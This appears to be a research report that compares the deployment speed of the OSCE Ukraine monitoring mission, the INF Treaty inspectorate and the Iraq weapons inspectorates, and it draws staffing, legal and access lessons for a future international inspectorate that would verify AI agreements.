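In February 2014, after months of protests, Ukraine's president left office and a new government took over. Russia then annexed Crimea. Ukraine asked for an OSCE mission on 3 March, but any of the OSCE's 57 states could block it, and Russia at first refused to discuss it. Lamberto Zannier, then the OSCE's secretary general, recalls in the OSCE study that Russia's ambassador asked how many Russians could take part. Zannier replied that the number would depend on Russia's share of the budget, and he thinks this helped end Russia's objections. The states could not agree about Crimea, so they kept the wording on the mission's area vague.

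The OSCE created the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine late on Friday 21 March 2014 and gave its secretariat 24 hours to send advance teams. John Crosby, who ran the mission's early operations, landed in Kyiv within hours, and 26 colleagues had joined him by Monday. Four teams left for the south and east on Tuesday. By 29 March the mission had two people in each of its ten designated locations. The first newly seconded monitors reached Kyiv on 30 March, and the hundredth monitor was in place on 22 April, well within the 90 days that the Brahimi report set for deploying complex UN missions. However, the OSCE had to move far fewer people.

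Officials had planned the Ukraine mission during the three weeks of negotiations before the vote, so they could publish the vacancies within minutes of it. More than 600 people had applied by 2 April, according to the OSCE (2014). The secretariat also sent one of its own directors to run the mission until a permanent head took over in mid-April, so decisions did not have to wait for one as they had in Kosovo.

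The OSCE picked the first 32 people from its internal list. They came from its secretariat and nine of its field missions, and all of them were in Ukraine within four days. Unlike the UN department heads of 2000, their managers released them and sometimes gave them cars to take, perhaps because the staff were borrowed only briefly. By the end of April, secondees had replaced all the borrowed monitors, though some borrowed administrators stayed longer.

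The OSCE kept only a small stock of laptops and satellite phones. For more expensive items, it had a database showing where to find them and contracts that let it buy them quickly. It bought every flak jacket in stock in Austria and had new armoured vehicles on a truck to Kyiv within days. It had no approved budget for 2014, so it paid for the first month from a contingency fund and savings from earlier years.

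Conditions in Ukraine also helped. The government had invited the mission, whereas Yugoslavia had accepted one under threat of bombing. The European Leadership Network notes that eastern Ukraine was tense but not yet violent in late March. Governments therefore had less reason to hesitate over sending unarmed monitors.

The OSCE also saved time by choosing monitors on their CVs alone, training them for only two days and running its field teams from hotels. An AI inspectorate could hardly skip vetting in the same way.

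### What remained slow

The later growth was much slower. The mission had permission to grow to 500 monitors, and planning for that began in April. It had 210 monitors on 25 May, about two months after it began. Armed groups then abducted two patrols of four monitors each, and the mission stopped expanding. In September it took on monitoring a ceasefire and urgently needed more people, but it still had only 358 monitors at the end of the year, 285 days after the decision to deploy the mission. Part of that delay was a deliberate response to danger, so it does not reliably show how fast the OSCE could recruit.

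The OSCE had negotiated a draft agreement on the mission's legal status with Ukraine before the vote, but the status took 12 weeks to settle because parliament had to approve the agreement. Until then the mission could not open bank accounts, sign contracts or import armoured vehicles in the normal way, so officials had to improvise.

New kinds of equipment took longer to obtain than cars and flak jackets. The OSCE invited bids for surveillance drones on 18 July, and the first one flew 97 days later, on 23 October. Four governments had offered military drones, but their defence ministries could not conclude the loan agreements because the OSCE's legal status was unclear, so the OSCE hired a commercial operator. Neukirch, a senior official in the department that planned the mission, presents the drones as another example of speed, and this probably was fast for a first attempt. But companies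 already sold drones in 2014, while some of the devices that researchers propose for checking AI chips have not been invented yet.

### Access after arrival

Monitors who were in the country could not always go where they needed to. From May 2014, armed men in eastern Ukraine held patrols at gunpoint, sometimes for hours. After the abductions, the mission suspended its work in areas outside government control and left only small groups in the cities of Donetsk and Luhansk. It later returned, but its patrols could not go out at night because nobody would guarantee their safety. Some bases it planned near the front never opened for the same reason. Cameras and drones filled some of these gaps until people jammed the drones or shot them down.

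By early 2015 restrictions on monitors' movement were so common that the mission listed them in its daily reports. They were still common in 2020, when monitors met almost 850, more than two a day, not counting those caused by mines and unexploded shells. About 96% were in areas outside government control, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021). The mission had about 800 monitors by then, so it was not short of people.

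Access in Kosovo is harder to judge because accounts differ. Loquai reports that the verifiers completed 120 patrols without difficulty on 18 March 1999, two days before they left. An account on ReliefWeb describes Yugoslav cooperation as often patchy and eventually non-existent. Yugoslavia also declared the head of mission unwelcome in January, after the massacre at Račak.

Ukraine's consent could not give monitors access to areas that its government did not control. A government that signs an AI agreement will normally control the land under its data centres, so its consent should do more to secure access. But the government may not hold the passwords and records that inspectors want to see, so the company that runs the site might also have to agree to cooperate, or be compelled to by law.

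Monitors also achieve little by reaching a site if nobody acts on what they find there. According to the OSCE study, nobody held the parties accountable for ceasefire violations. GPPi's *Presence without Power*, which draws lessons from Ukraine for a future ceasefire mission, argues that monitors could be useful if a strong military presence or a system of economic sanctions backed them.

### How much the roster explains

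The Kosovo mission grew more than twice as fast as the Ukraine mission, despite its reputation for slowness. It had 1,020 international staff after 96 days, an average of about 74 new people a week, although some were probably diplomatic observers who were already in Kosovo. The Ukraine mission had 284 after 65 days, or about 31 a week. The OSCE missed its target without a roster in 1998 and met its target with one in 2014, but the targets were very different, so the comparison doesn't prove that rosters work.

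If its target had been 100, the Kosovo mission might well have looked like a success. It passed 100 international staff between day 22 and day 52, and had roughly 140 verifiers in the field by day 52. The Ukraine mission reached 100 monitors on day 32, at most a few weeks ahead of the Kosovo mission.

The main difference was in the first week. On day 4 the Ukraine mission already had teams outside the capital, while on day 22 the Kosovo mission had 60 people in its headquarters and training centre. The internal list helped the Ukraine mission start quickly, but only because the OSCE had 16 field missions to borrow staff from. Neukirch points out that borrowing staff was an old idea, and that what was new was that the list showed personnel officers at once who was available and what languages and experience they had. Without it they would have had to phone around, which might have added days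 but probably not months. In Kosovo, 32 borrowed people would have made up less than 2% of the planned mission, but they could have opened offices and started hiring.

Preparation before the vote probably mattered more. In 2014 the secretariat had three weeks to plan a mission it had helped to propose. In 1998 Holbrooke negotiated the mission's outline with Milošević, and the OSCE had 12 days between the announcement and its formal decision. When its members met in Vienna on 16 October to discuss the mission's structure, only the United States had a detailed proposal. Pesko (2017), like Neukirch, traces the speed in Ukraine to several changes the OSCE had made since 2011, including the inventory of equipment and the transfer of staff. Neither tries to separate the effects of these changes, and nobody could do so reliably from only two missions.

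A new AI inspectorate would have no field missions to borrow staff from, so at first it would need a list of people in other organisations whose employers had agreed to release them. An existing agency that took on the job could reassign its own staff, as the OSCE did, provided that some of them already understood AI. Either could draft its job descriptions and legal agreements while governments were still negotiating. It would also have to ask early which approvals need a vote in parliament, as the monitors' legal status did in Ukraine.

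## The INF Treaty of 1987: inspectors trained before the treaty took effect

The OSCE had three weeks to prepare for Ukraine before its members voted. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost seven months between signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and starting inspections, and they used the time to recruit, train and rehearse. On 1 July 1988, the first day the treaty allowed inspections, both had teams ready to fly. Within 60 days, American teams had inspected 129 Soviet sites.

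Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each would send its own officials to count the other's missiles and watch their destruction. Neither country had much practice at this. Their closest experience came from the Stockholm Document, a 1986 agreement that let 35 states inspect each other's large military exercises. Those states carried out five inspections in 1987, including one by the United States.

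### From signature to the first inspection

The American preparations are much better documented than the Soviet ones. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) describes the American ones in detail. Harahan was the official historian of the US inspection agency, so his judgements may favour it, but his dates and numbers are specific.

| Date | Days after signature | Event |
|---|---|---|
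| 1 December 1987 | 7 days before | A ten-person military task force starts planning |
| 8 December 1987 | 0 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |
| 15 January 1988 | 38 | Reagan orders the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency |
| 8 February 1988 | 62 | The agency's first 40 or so staff start work |
| Mid-March 1988 | About 100 | The agency has identified 200 inspectors |
| 7 April 1988 | 121 | Practice inspections begin |
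| 1 June 1988 | 176 | The treaty enters into force |
| 1 July 1988 | 206 | The first inspectors arrive in Moscow and California |
| 29 August 1988 | 265 | Both sides finish their baseline inspections |

The task force's leader recalled that he started with no money, no people and no structure. His team first had to decide which part of the government should run the inspections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency specialised in such treaties, but it had 188 people and a $29 million budget. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people and a $293 billion budget, and the task force thought it could set up an inspectorate in 90 days. Some officials at the State Department and the arms control agency objected because they wanted a larger role. The National Security Council chose the Defense Department in mid-December, within about two weeks of the task force's first meeting.

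The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) became a separate agency within the department because the task force's leader feared that a subordinate office would struggle to compete for people and money. An existing defence agency handled its logistics. Early estimates were that the work would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. OSIA could start well before it reached that size because nearly all its first staff were already on the government payroll.

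OSIA's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been the US Army's attaché in Moscow. He personally chose the officers who would lead the 20 inspection teams. Most had served for at least 15 years, spoke Russian and had commanded small units. The team leaders then helped select their deputies, linguists and weapons specialists. Some of the officers had served in the American units that operated the missiles covered by the treaty, and others had helped negotiate it. By mid-March, about five weeks after the first staff arrived, OSIA had also found 50 escorts to accompany Soviet inspectors at American sites.

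Lajoie did not expect to have time for a full training programme, so he looked for people whose judgement he could trust. Most recruits took an introductory course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior officials, and the linguists took an intensive Russian course. After these courses, the recruits learned mainly by rehearsing.

Even the Defense Department had trouble finding enough people. OSIA was soon short of support and logistics staff, and 60- to 70-hour weeks were normal. One officer spent her time persuading the armed services to release more Russian speakers and missile specialists. At times during the baseline inspections, fewer than 15 of OSIA's 120 staff were left in Washington. Congress later found, in a statute available on the US government site govinfo, that the treaty was placing "severe stress" on the supply of qualified people. The statute called for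 a database of people with the technical or language skills for future inspections.

### Practice inspections

Between April and early June 1988, OSIA rehearsed inspections at all 31 American sites, in the United States and Western Europe, that Soviet inspectors would be entitled to visit. One American team acted as the inspectors and another as the escorts. The inspecting team spoke Russian, worked from the site diagrams in the treaty, and usually went over the whole site twice. Several thousand people who worked with the missiles also took part. The exercises tested transport, communications and security as well as the inspectors.

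Two of OSIA's senior officers wanted to postpone the rehearsals, partly because several team leaders were not yet available. Lajoie refused because a Senate committee had approved the treaty on 30 March and he thought the full Senate might follow within weeks. After about six weeks, nearly all the inspectors and escorts, except those who would monitor factory gates, had done at least one practice inspection.

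Robert Yablonski, one of the senior escorts, told Harahan that the rehearsals were useful because they let the Americans make their mistakes before the real inspections began. They also showed how much OSIA depended on other organisations. It owned no bases or aircraft, so it had to use the authority in its charter to get those organisations to act. The rehearsals were limited because American teams could practise only on American missiles at American bases. Harahan says the team leaders found them useful but grew more tense as the date approached. The Soviet Union held similar exercises at its own sites.

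OSIA arranged aircraft at about the same time. The treaty gave hosts nine hours to get inspectors to a site, and scheduled commercial flights might not meet that deadline. Leasing a fleet would have cost more than $50 million a year. On 6 April Lajoie met the head of the US Air Force's transport command, who agreed to fly the teams. During the 60 days of baseline inspections, the command flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia.

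The Soviet government gave the job to its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, one of two communications offices that the countries had agreed in September 1987 to set up. Its head, General Vladimir Medvedev, told a Soviet newspaper that his staff were mainly senior missile officers, with some younger translators, and averaged a little over 40 years old. Both governments therefore started with people who already knew the weapons.

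Some American experts had expected the treaty to enter into force by 1 April, which would have allowed inspections from 1 May. Ratification took two months longer, which gave OSIA more time to prepare. OSIA began its first inspection on 1 July, 168 days after Reagan's order. If Reagan had waited until the treaty entered into force to give that order, and the work had taken just as long, the first American inspectors would have arrived in mid-November.

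### How the treaty prevented delays

The treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), set out many of the practical arrangements. Each government had to hand over its lists of proposed inspectors and aircrew, each with at most 200 names, within a day of entry into force. The other side then had 20 days to respond to the names and 30 days to issue visas, which had to be valid for at least two years. Baseline inspections could not start until 30 days after entry into force, which was almost exactly the time these steps required.

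Proposed factory-gate monitors were accepted unless the other side objected, but the other side had to confirm its agreement to travelling inspectors and aircrew, which left slightly more room for delay. Sudan later used approvals and visas to delay the mission in Darfur. The INF Treaty set deadlines for both, but deadlines work only if the host wants to keep the treaty.

The protocol also named the 11 places where inspectors could enter, including Washington, San Francisco and Moscow. Inspection aircraft had a standing diplomatic clearance, so nobody had to negotiate each flight.

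A baseline inspection team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but did not name the site until 4 to 48 hours after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there and one hour for a safety briefing. A team that named the site as early as possible could start work within about 30 hours of giving notice, and the people at the site would have only around nine hours' warning. The team could then inspect for up to 24 hours, or up to 32 if the hosts agreed.

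Inspectors could bring measuring devices, portable scales, radiation detectors and cameras, although in most inspections only the hosts could operate the cameras. The hosts could examine everything at the point of entry. American and Soviet officials settled more than 100 practical questions in three rounds of talks between March and May 1988. They even agreed that inspectors could carry a notebook, a torch and a compass.

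Inspections began before the inspection procedures were final. A joint commission that first met in June 1988 agreed to apply the procedures provisionally, and the two governments signed the full version only on 21 December 1989, nearly 18 months after the first inspection. Site declarations caused no delay either. According to the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), when the two sides signed the treaty, they exchanged the numbers and locations of all the items it covered.

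Many of the missiles were in allied countries such as West Germany, Italy and Czechoslovakia, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspections there needed those governments' consent. An AI agreement could face the same requirement if it covered data centres that American or Chinese companies run abroad.

### The first inspections and the factory gates

On 1 July 1988 the first American team flew from Frankfurt to Moscow and asked to see a missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. The team began its inspection just after midnight Greenwich Mean Time and finished about eight hours later. On the same day, 72 Soviet inspectors landed at an air force base in California.

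By 29 August the 20 American teams had carried out 114 baseline inspections, an average of about six per team in two months. These inspections covered 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. At the remaining site, a missile factory at Votkinsk, the Americans had set up permanent monitoring instead. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer sites to check, carried out 31 inspections.

That many teams could finish even slow inspections fairly quickly. If each inspection took two weeks, four teams would need 30 weeks to complete the baseline round at the 60 declared data centres in the earlier example, while 20 teams would need six weeks. But 20 teams of ten would require 200 inspectors, and governments have far fewer AI specialists than the two superpowers had missile officers.

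Permanent monitoring also began in July. The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, a missile banned by the treaty, and was still making the similar but longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors had to make sure no SS-20 left the factory inside a slightly larger SS-25, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains. Up to 30 of them could live near the factory and watch its gates around the clock, but they could not go inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

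The monitors arrived before some of their procedures and facilities were ready. The two governments had to negotiate over permanent housing and monitoring systems, and they did not sign an agreed statement on procedures at Votkinsk until December 1988, about five months after monitoring began. The monitors also needed special equipment to tell the two missiles apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a radiation detector that experts developed to do this using the neutrons the warheads gave off.

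Inspectors watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles by May 1991. Lajoie said in 1988 that inspections gave more confidence about particular sites, but that inspectors could not go anywhere at any time. Both countries still relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for undeclared missiles.

### A model for the United States and China?

An agreement between the United States and China could copy much of the INF arrangement. With only two parties, each could send its own national teams, so neither would have to wait for an international organisation to agree its budget or allocate its posts. Each government would still need people to run the inspections, but they could work within an existing department, as they did in the United States and the Soviet Union in 1988.

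The first INF inspectors arrived 206 days after the treaty was signed. The treaty took 176 days to enter into force, and its terms added another 30. At the most recent rate of progress mentioned earlier, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow to about 3.7 times as long in that time. Under a US-China agreement that took effect at signature, inspections could start sooner. OSIA put nearly all its inspectors through a rehearsal within about 100 days of its first staff starting work, so a similar agency might be ready in three or four months if it could find suitable people as easily.

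Finding specialists would be harder for an AI agreement, because most people who understand large AI training runs work for companies, whereas the American government could draw its weapons specialists from its own missile units. Language would narrow the choice further. The INF protocol required at least two members of each team to speak the host's language, so 20 teams needed at least 40 speakers. The United States ran short even after decades of training military linguists and Soviet specialists.

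The sites were also easier to open to inspectors than AI data centres would be. All 161 were declared, and most were military bases whose commanders had to follow orders. Private companies owned some of the American plants and took part in the rehearsals, but they were defence contractors with a strong interest in pleasing the government. An AI company may have less reason to cooperate, and its data centres may be running work for thousands of customers.

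The largest difference is what inspectors have to check. INF inspectors counted large objects, and they could only look at the outside of a missile and measure it. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way if they could get close enough to identify them, but a count would not show what the chips were doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has nothing comparable to the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors use, because methods for examining the inside of a model do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

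Much of the speed after signature also came from work done before it. Negotiators spent most of the years after preliminary talks began in 1980 disputing which missiles to limit, and the Soviet Union walked out for over a year. The United States presented an outline of its verification proposals in February 1986 and a full set in March 1987, nine months before the signing. The first inspection took place almost 16 months after the full set was presented. Negotiators on AI could shorten that period by borrowing the INF rules on inspector lists, visas and points of entry, which have little to do with missiles. But they would have to write the rules on what inspectors may examine almost from scratch.

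Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about the comparison. He points out that the two superpowers agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was probably at least as sensitive as a data centre's location. He thinks the main difficulties of checking AI chips could become manageable, but only if researchers develop secure and affordable ways to inspect them without exposing secrets. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. The INF Treaty was such a start for nuclear weapons, since Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

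Until such methods exist, a US-China inspectorate would probably have to rely on chip counts, records and interviews. Either government could rehearse these before there is an agreement. OSIA practised entirely at American and allied sites, so it needed nothing from Moscow. A government that rehearsed at a few domestic data centres could find out how long an inspection takes and what the companies refuse to show, in time to change the text of the agreement.

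## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 and 2002

Iraq accepted inspectors in 1991 because it had just lost a war, whereas the American and Soviet governments had agreed to admit each other's inspectors before they rehearsed for the INF inspections. The UN Security Council created an inspectorate for Iraq from almost nothing, and the first team arrived 41 days after the Council's resolution. In 2002 a second inspectorate started work 19 days after a new resolution. It had hired and trained people in advance, and had waited almost three years for Iraq to let it in.

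### Forty-one days in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States expelled the Iraqi army in February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had 15 days to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and would then have to give them up under international supervision. An embargo on Iraqi oil would continue until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had done this. Iraq accepted on 6 April.

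The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, took on the nuclear inspections. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the other weapons and provided the IAEA with money and transport. Before the war, the IAEA had inspected Iraq twice a year without noticing a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States therefore wanted UNSCOM to do the nuclear work too, but France and Britain insisted on a role for the IAEA, according to *Iraq Disarmed* (2023) by Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who was UNSCOM's first chairman.

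The IAEA nevertheless sent the first team. The table shows when the first team for each type of weapon entered Iraq, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1991).

| Type of weapon | Inspecting body | Arrival in Iraq | Days after Resolution 687 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA | 14 May 1991 | 41 |
| Chemical | UNSCOM | 9 June 1991 | 67 |
| Missiles | UNSCOM | 30 June 1991 | 88 |
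| Biological | UNSCOM | 2 August 1991 | 121 |

The IAEA's head, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team of six people on 15 April to plan and lead the nuclear inspections. The team had no budget for the inspections, but it could call on the agency's safeguards department, whose inspectors were already trained and used to working together. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that Blix agreed to release anybody the team asked for. Perricos refused to move his office out of the department because he did not want his colleagues to see him as an outsider. UNSCOM had three or four people when he asked it for help with transport, but they found him a plane.

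The first team had about 35 members. Governments supplied the experts in uranium enrichment and weapons design that the IAEA lacked, and other specialists dealt with unexploded bombs. Thorne (1992) argues in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that UNSCOM took longer because its inspectors did not come from an established organisation. Thorne belonged to the Action Team and had some reason to praise it, but the 26-day gap between the first nuclear inspection and the first chemical one fits his explanation. UNSCOM's job was also harder because no international body had ever inspected chemical, biological or missile sites in this way, so UNSCOM had to write the procedures as well as find the people.

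### How UNSCOM borrowed an inspectorate

According to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), published by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, UNSCOM started in April 1991 with a few officials from the UN's disarmament department and had no more than a dozen officers at its headquarters in its first months. It asked governments to lend it experts. Many were advising diplomats negotiating a chemical weapons treaty in Geneva, and others worked in national laboratories. Their governments kept paying their salaries, and UNSCOM paid for their travel and daily expenses.

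Governments lent most of the equipment too. Britain provided eight Land Rovers with trailers for the first nuclear inspection. It sent three experts, gas detectors, protective equipment and an air force plane for the first chemical inspection. Its defence laboratory at Porton Down analysed a sample afterwards. That summer UNSCOM opened a field office in Bahrain with two aircraft. Inspectors gathered there for a few days' training, flew into Iraq for their inspection and went home. By mid-November UNSCOM and the IAEA had completed 20 inspections this way.

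UNSCOM also settled its legal rights quickly. On 14 May, the day the first team arrived, Iraq and the UN agreed that inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy records, take samples and bring in their own equipment. Iraq was in a much weaker position to bargain than Ukraine, where OSCE monitors waited 12 weeks for their legal status although the country had invited them.

Finding enough money took much longer. The Council decided in June 1991 that Iraq should pay for the inspections from its oil sales, but the sales did not produce the money. UNSCOM drew on Iraqi assets that foreign banks had frozen, but these did not cover its costs, so it put considerable effort into asking governments for cash and equipment. Its finances became secure only in mid-1996, when Iraq accepted a plan to export limited amounts of oil under UN control to pay for food and medicine. UNSCOM and the IAEA received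 0.8% of the proceeds.

### What borrowing cost

UNSCOM did not control how long its inspectors stayed. Most took part in only one or two inspections, because their governments wanted them back or they were not available again. Experts whom governments lent for longer still stayed only between a few months and a year. By 1993 UNSCOM had concluded that these stays were too short, because inspectors needed detailed knowledge of Iraq's old weapons programmes to recognise what they were looking at.

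UNSCOM relied on national laboratories, which made its findings easier to dispute. It sometimes had a sample analysed by only one laboratory, usually kept none of the material for a second test, and gave none to Iraq. Iraq contested several of the results.

The most serious problem was the loyalty of the staff. In 1998 UNSCOM's headquarters had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them lent by governments. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes difficult to show that these people answered only to UNSCOM. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Inspections had already stopped in 1998 because Iraq had blocked access, but the reports gave Iraq's complaint some support and made it harder to send UNSCOM back.

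UNSCOM's inspectors depended on what intelligence agencies knew, so UNSCOM could not have refused to deal with them. The first nuclear team found most of the uranium fuel it was looking for but no proof of a secret weapons programme. After it left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near the site it had visited. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. Thorne describes how the second team chased the equipment from one military camp to another and eventually photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with it. The following month, Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme.

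An AI inspectorate that borrowed staff from AI companies would probably face similar suspicion, because those companies would like to know how their rivals' systems work. An engineer on loan for six months could take that knowledge back to their employer, even if the employer hadn't asked for it. Long-term employees would be less of a risk, especially if their contracts limited where they could work next. However, the inspectorate would have to pay their full salaries and wait for them to leave their old jobs, while a borrowed expert could start within weeks.

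### UNMOVIC prepares without access

The Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) on 17 December 1999. Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA, became its chairman in January 2000, and the Council approved his plan for the organisation in mid-April, according to UNMOVIC. Appointing a head and agreeing a structure therefore took about four months, even though there were no inspections to run.

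Blix's plan dealt with most of the complaints about UNSCOM. The UN employed nearly all of UNMOVIC's staff directly. Governments could still provide intelligence, but only to Blix and one small office, and UNMOVIC was not to give any in return. At least two laboratories would test each sample sent abroad, and Iraq would get part of the sample. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, so it could train inspectors on the instruments they would use in Iraq.

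The plan combined a permanent headquarters with a roster. People on the roster took UNMOVIC's training course and became UN staff on short contracts when UNMOVIC needed them in Iraq. In November 2001, nearly two years after its creation, UNMOVIC had 46 professional staff of 24 nationalities at headquarters and 180 experts of 36 nationalities on the roster, according to the United Nations. UNMOVIC (2002) reported that the roster had grown to about 230 by May 2002, after a fifth basic course. By the end of November 2002, headquarters had 73 professional staff and the roster had 267 people, including support staff.

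A basic course usually lasted about a month and trained just over 50 people. Trainees studied Iraq's weapons programmes, civilian equipment that could also be used to make weapons, sampling, safety and Iraqi culture. Governments hosted the courses. Each course added only a few dozen people, so the roster grew slowly. By May 2002, more than 80 people on the roster had also taken specialised training.

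UNMOVIC could afford all this because it too received a share of Iraq's oil revenue, as its *Basic facts* page explains. Iraq was therefore paying for inspectors it refused to admit, and it could not easily stop because the same exports paid for its food and medicine. UNMOVIC received the money whether or not inspections took place, so it could hire people and sign contracts without asking governments for donations, which UNSCOM had done.

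While they waited, UNMOVIC's staff studied satellite images and public sources, listed the questions that UNSCOM had left open and drafted a handbook for inspectors. Much of this work stayed useful because it concerned weapons that Iraq had built before 1991. AI inspectors' knowledge would go out of date faster. If AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, experts who waited as long as UNMOVIC's did would need retraining at least once before their first inspection.

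### Nineteen days in 2002

On 16 September 2002, with the United States threatening to invade, Iraq announced that inspectors could return without conditions. Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, met Iraqi officials in Vienna two weeks later, but Iraq's written replies did not settle some practical points. The Council settled them on 8 November in Resolution 1441, which made the arrangements binding on Iraq, strengthened the inspectors' powers and gave them 45 days to start. During the negotiations, UNMOVIC ran a sixth training course and arranged a supply base in Cyprus.

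| Date | Days after Resolution 1441 | UNMOVIC and IAEA presence in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2002 | 10 | Advance team of about 30 |
| 27 November 2002 | 19 | First inspections |
| 10 December 2002 | 32 | 70 inspectors |
| Late December 2002 | About 48 | 105 inspectors |
| 28 January 2003 | 81 | 111 inspectors among 251 staff |
| 17 March 2003 | 129 | Last inspections |

The November dates come from UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). The numbers of inspectors come from the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002), a later IAEA statement and IAEA (2003).

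UNMOVIC's first 11 inspectors all came from its headquarters, so its permanent staff made the start on day 19 possible. The groups that followed came from its roster. UNMOVIC had planned to have around 100 inspectors in Iraq by the end of December, and it had 99.

By 17 March UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them never inspected before, and the IAEA had carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* gives a lower combined total of over 750 inspections at 550 sites. Either count is high for less than 16 weeks. By the first count, UNMOVIC alone averaged between six and seven inspections a day.

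Equipment again arrived later than people. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) lists eight helicopters, a chemical laboratory and ground-penetrating radar in use by the end of February, but the surveillance cameras were still in Cyprus. The first U-2 reconnaissance plane flew on 17 February, 101 days after the resolution, because Iraq had not formally accepted such flights until a week before. A branch office opened in a Mosul hotel in January, but a second, in Basra, never opened.

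UNMOVIC still needed some help from governments. The United States flew the U-2, France flew another reconnaissance plane, New Zealand sent medical and communications staff, and about a dozen countries provided intelligence. But the UN employed the inspectors and hired companies to operate the helicopters.

### What the preparation achieved

UNMOVIC's first inspection came 48 days sooner after the Council's resolution than UNSCOM's had in 1991, but UNMOVIC took longer to start after Iraq's acceptance. It began 72 days after Iraq's announcement of 16 September, while UNSCOM began 64 days after Iraq accepted Resolution 687. The inspectors spent most of those 72 days waiting for Iraq and the Council to agree on terms. Inspections began 14 days after Iraq confirmed on 13 November that it would deal with Resolution 1441.

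The larger gain was in the number of inspectors who followed. In 1991 UNSCOM sent a series of teams, mostly for visits of about a week or two. In 2002 UNMOVIC had about 100 inspectors based in Iraq a month after its first inspection, and all of them had taken the same training. This was possible partly because UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives, its agreements with Iraq and its old offices in Baghdad.

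This preparation did not get the inspectors into Iraq. UNMOVIC had existed for 1,057 days when the Council adopted Resolution 1441. It was already advertising its readiness when it had 178 people on its roster, according to UN News' *UN weapons inspections teams ready to work in Iraq if Baghdad cooperates*. Iraq still refused to cooperate, even though UNMOVIC pointed out that doing so could lead to the lifting of sanctions and the Council had offered to suspend them after 120 days of cooperation. A trained inspectorate does little to persuade a government to admit inspectors, but it can save weeks or months once the government has agreed.

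### Would Iraq have cooperated without the threat of force?

These cases may be a poor guide to AI inspections, because Iraq let inspectors in only when it faced attack. In 1991 Iraq opposed UN helicopter flights until the United States warned of new military action, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). It later refused inspectors for almost three years despite an offer to suspend sanctions, then gave way within weeks once an American invasion looked likely.

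The threat of war seems to explain Iraq's decision to let inspectors return better than the Security Council's unity does. Iraq announced that they could return almost eight weeks before the Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1441. A united Council probably helped the inspectors afterwards. The Washington Institute argued that UNMOVIC could succeed only if the Council supported it, and Ekéus describes how the permanent members had split in the 1990s, when Russia, France and China favoured easing sanctions and the United States and Britain opposed it.

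Force was less effective at keeping the inspectors in Iraq. Iraq refused the second nuclear team access to a military camp in June 1991 and held another team in a Baghdad car park for about four days that September. After further resistance, the United States fired cruise missiles at a target in the Baghdad area in January 1993. Iraq blocked the inspectors again in 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed the country that December, but the inspectors did not return for almost four years.

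By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had received prompt access to virtually every site it chose, with no convincing sign that Iraq knew in advance where inspectors were going. But Iraq's declaration of more than 12,000 pages contained little new about its weapons, and the threat of war persuaded few people to talk privately. UNMOVIC asked 28 people for interviews without an Iraqi official present. All refused at first, and only three had changed their minds by early February. Such refusals would matter even more for AI inspectors, who would probably have to rely heavily on interviews early on.

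The military threat also ended the inspections. The UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began the next day. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, reported that inspectors had found no evidence of continuing programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but that a long list of old weapons remained unaccounted for. Inspectors had time to interview only a handful of the people who had supposedly destroyed some of these weapons in 1991. Iraq had destroyed only 50 of the 75 deployed missiles that UNMOVIC had ordered it to give up.

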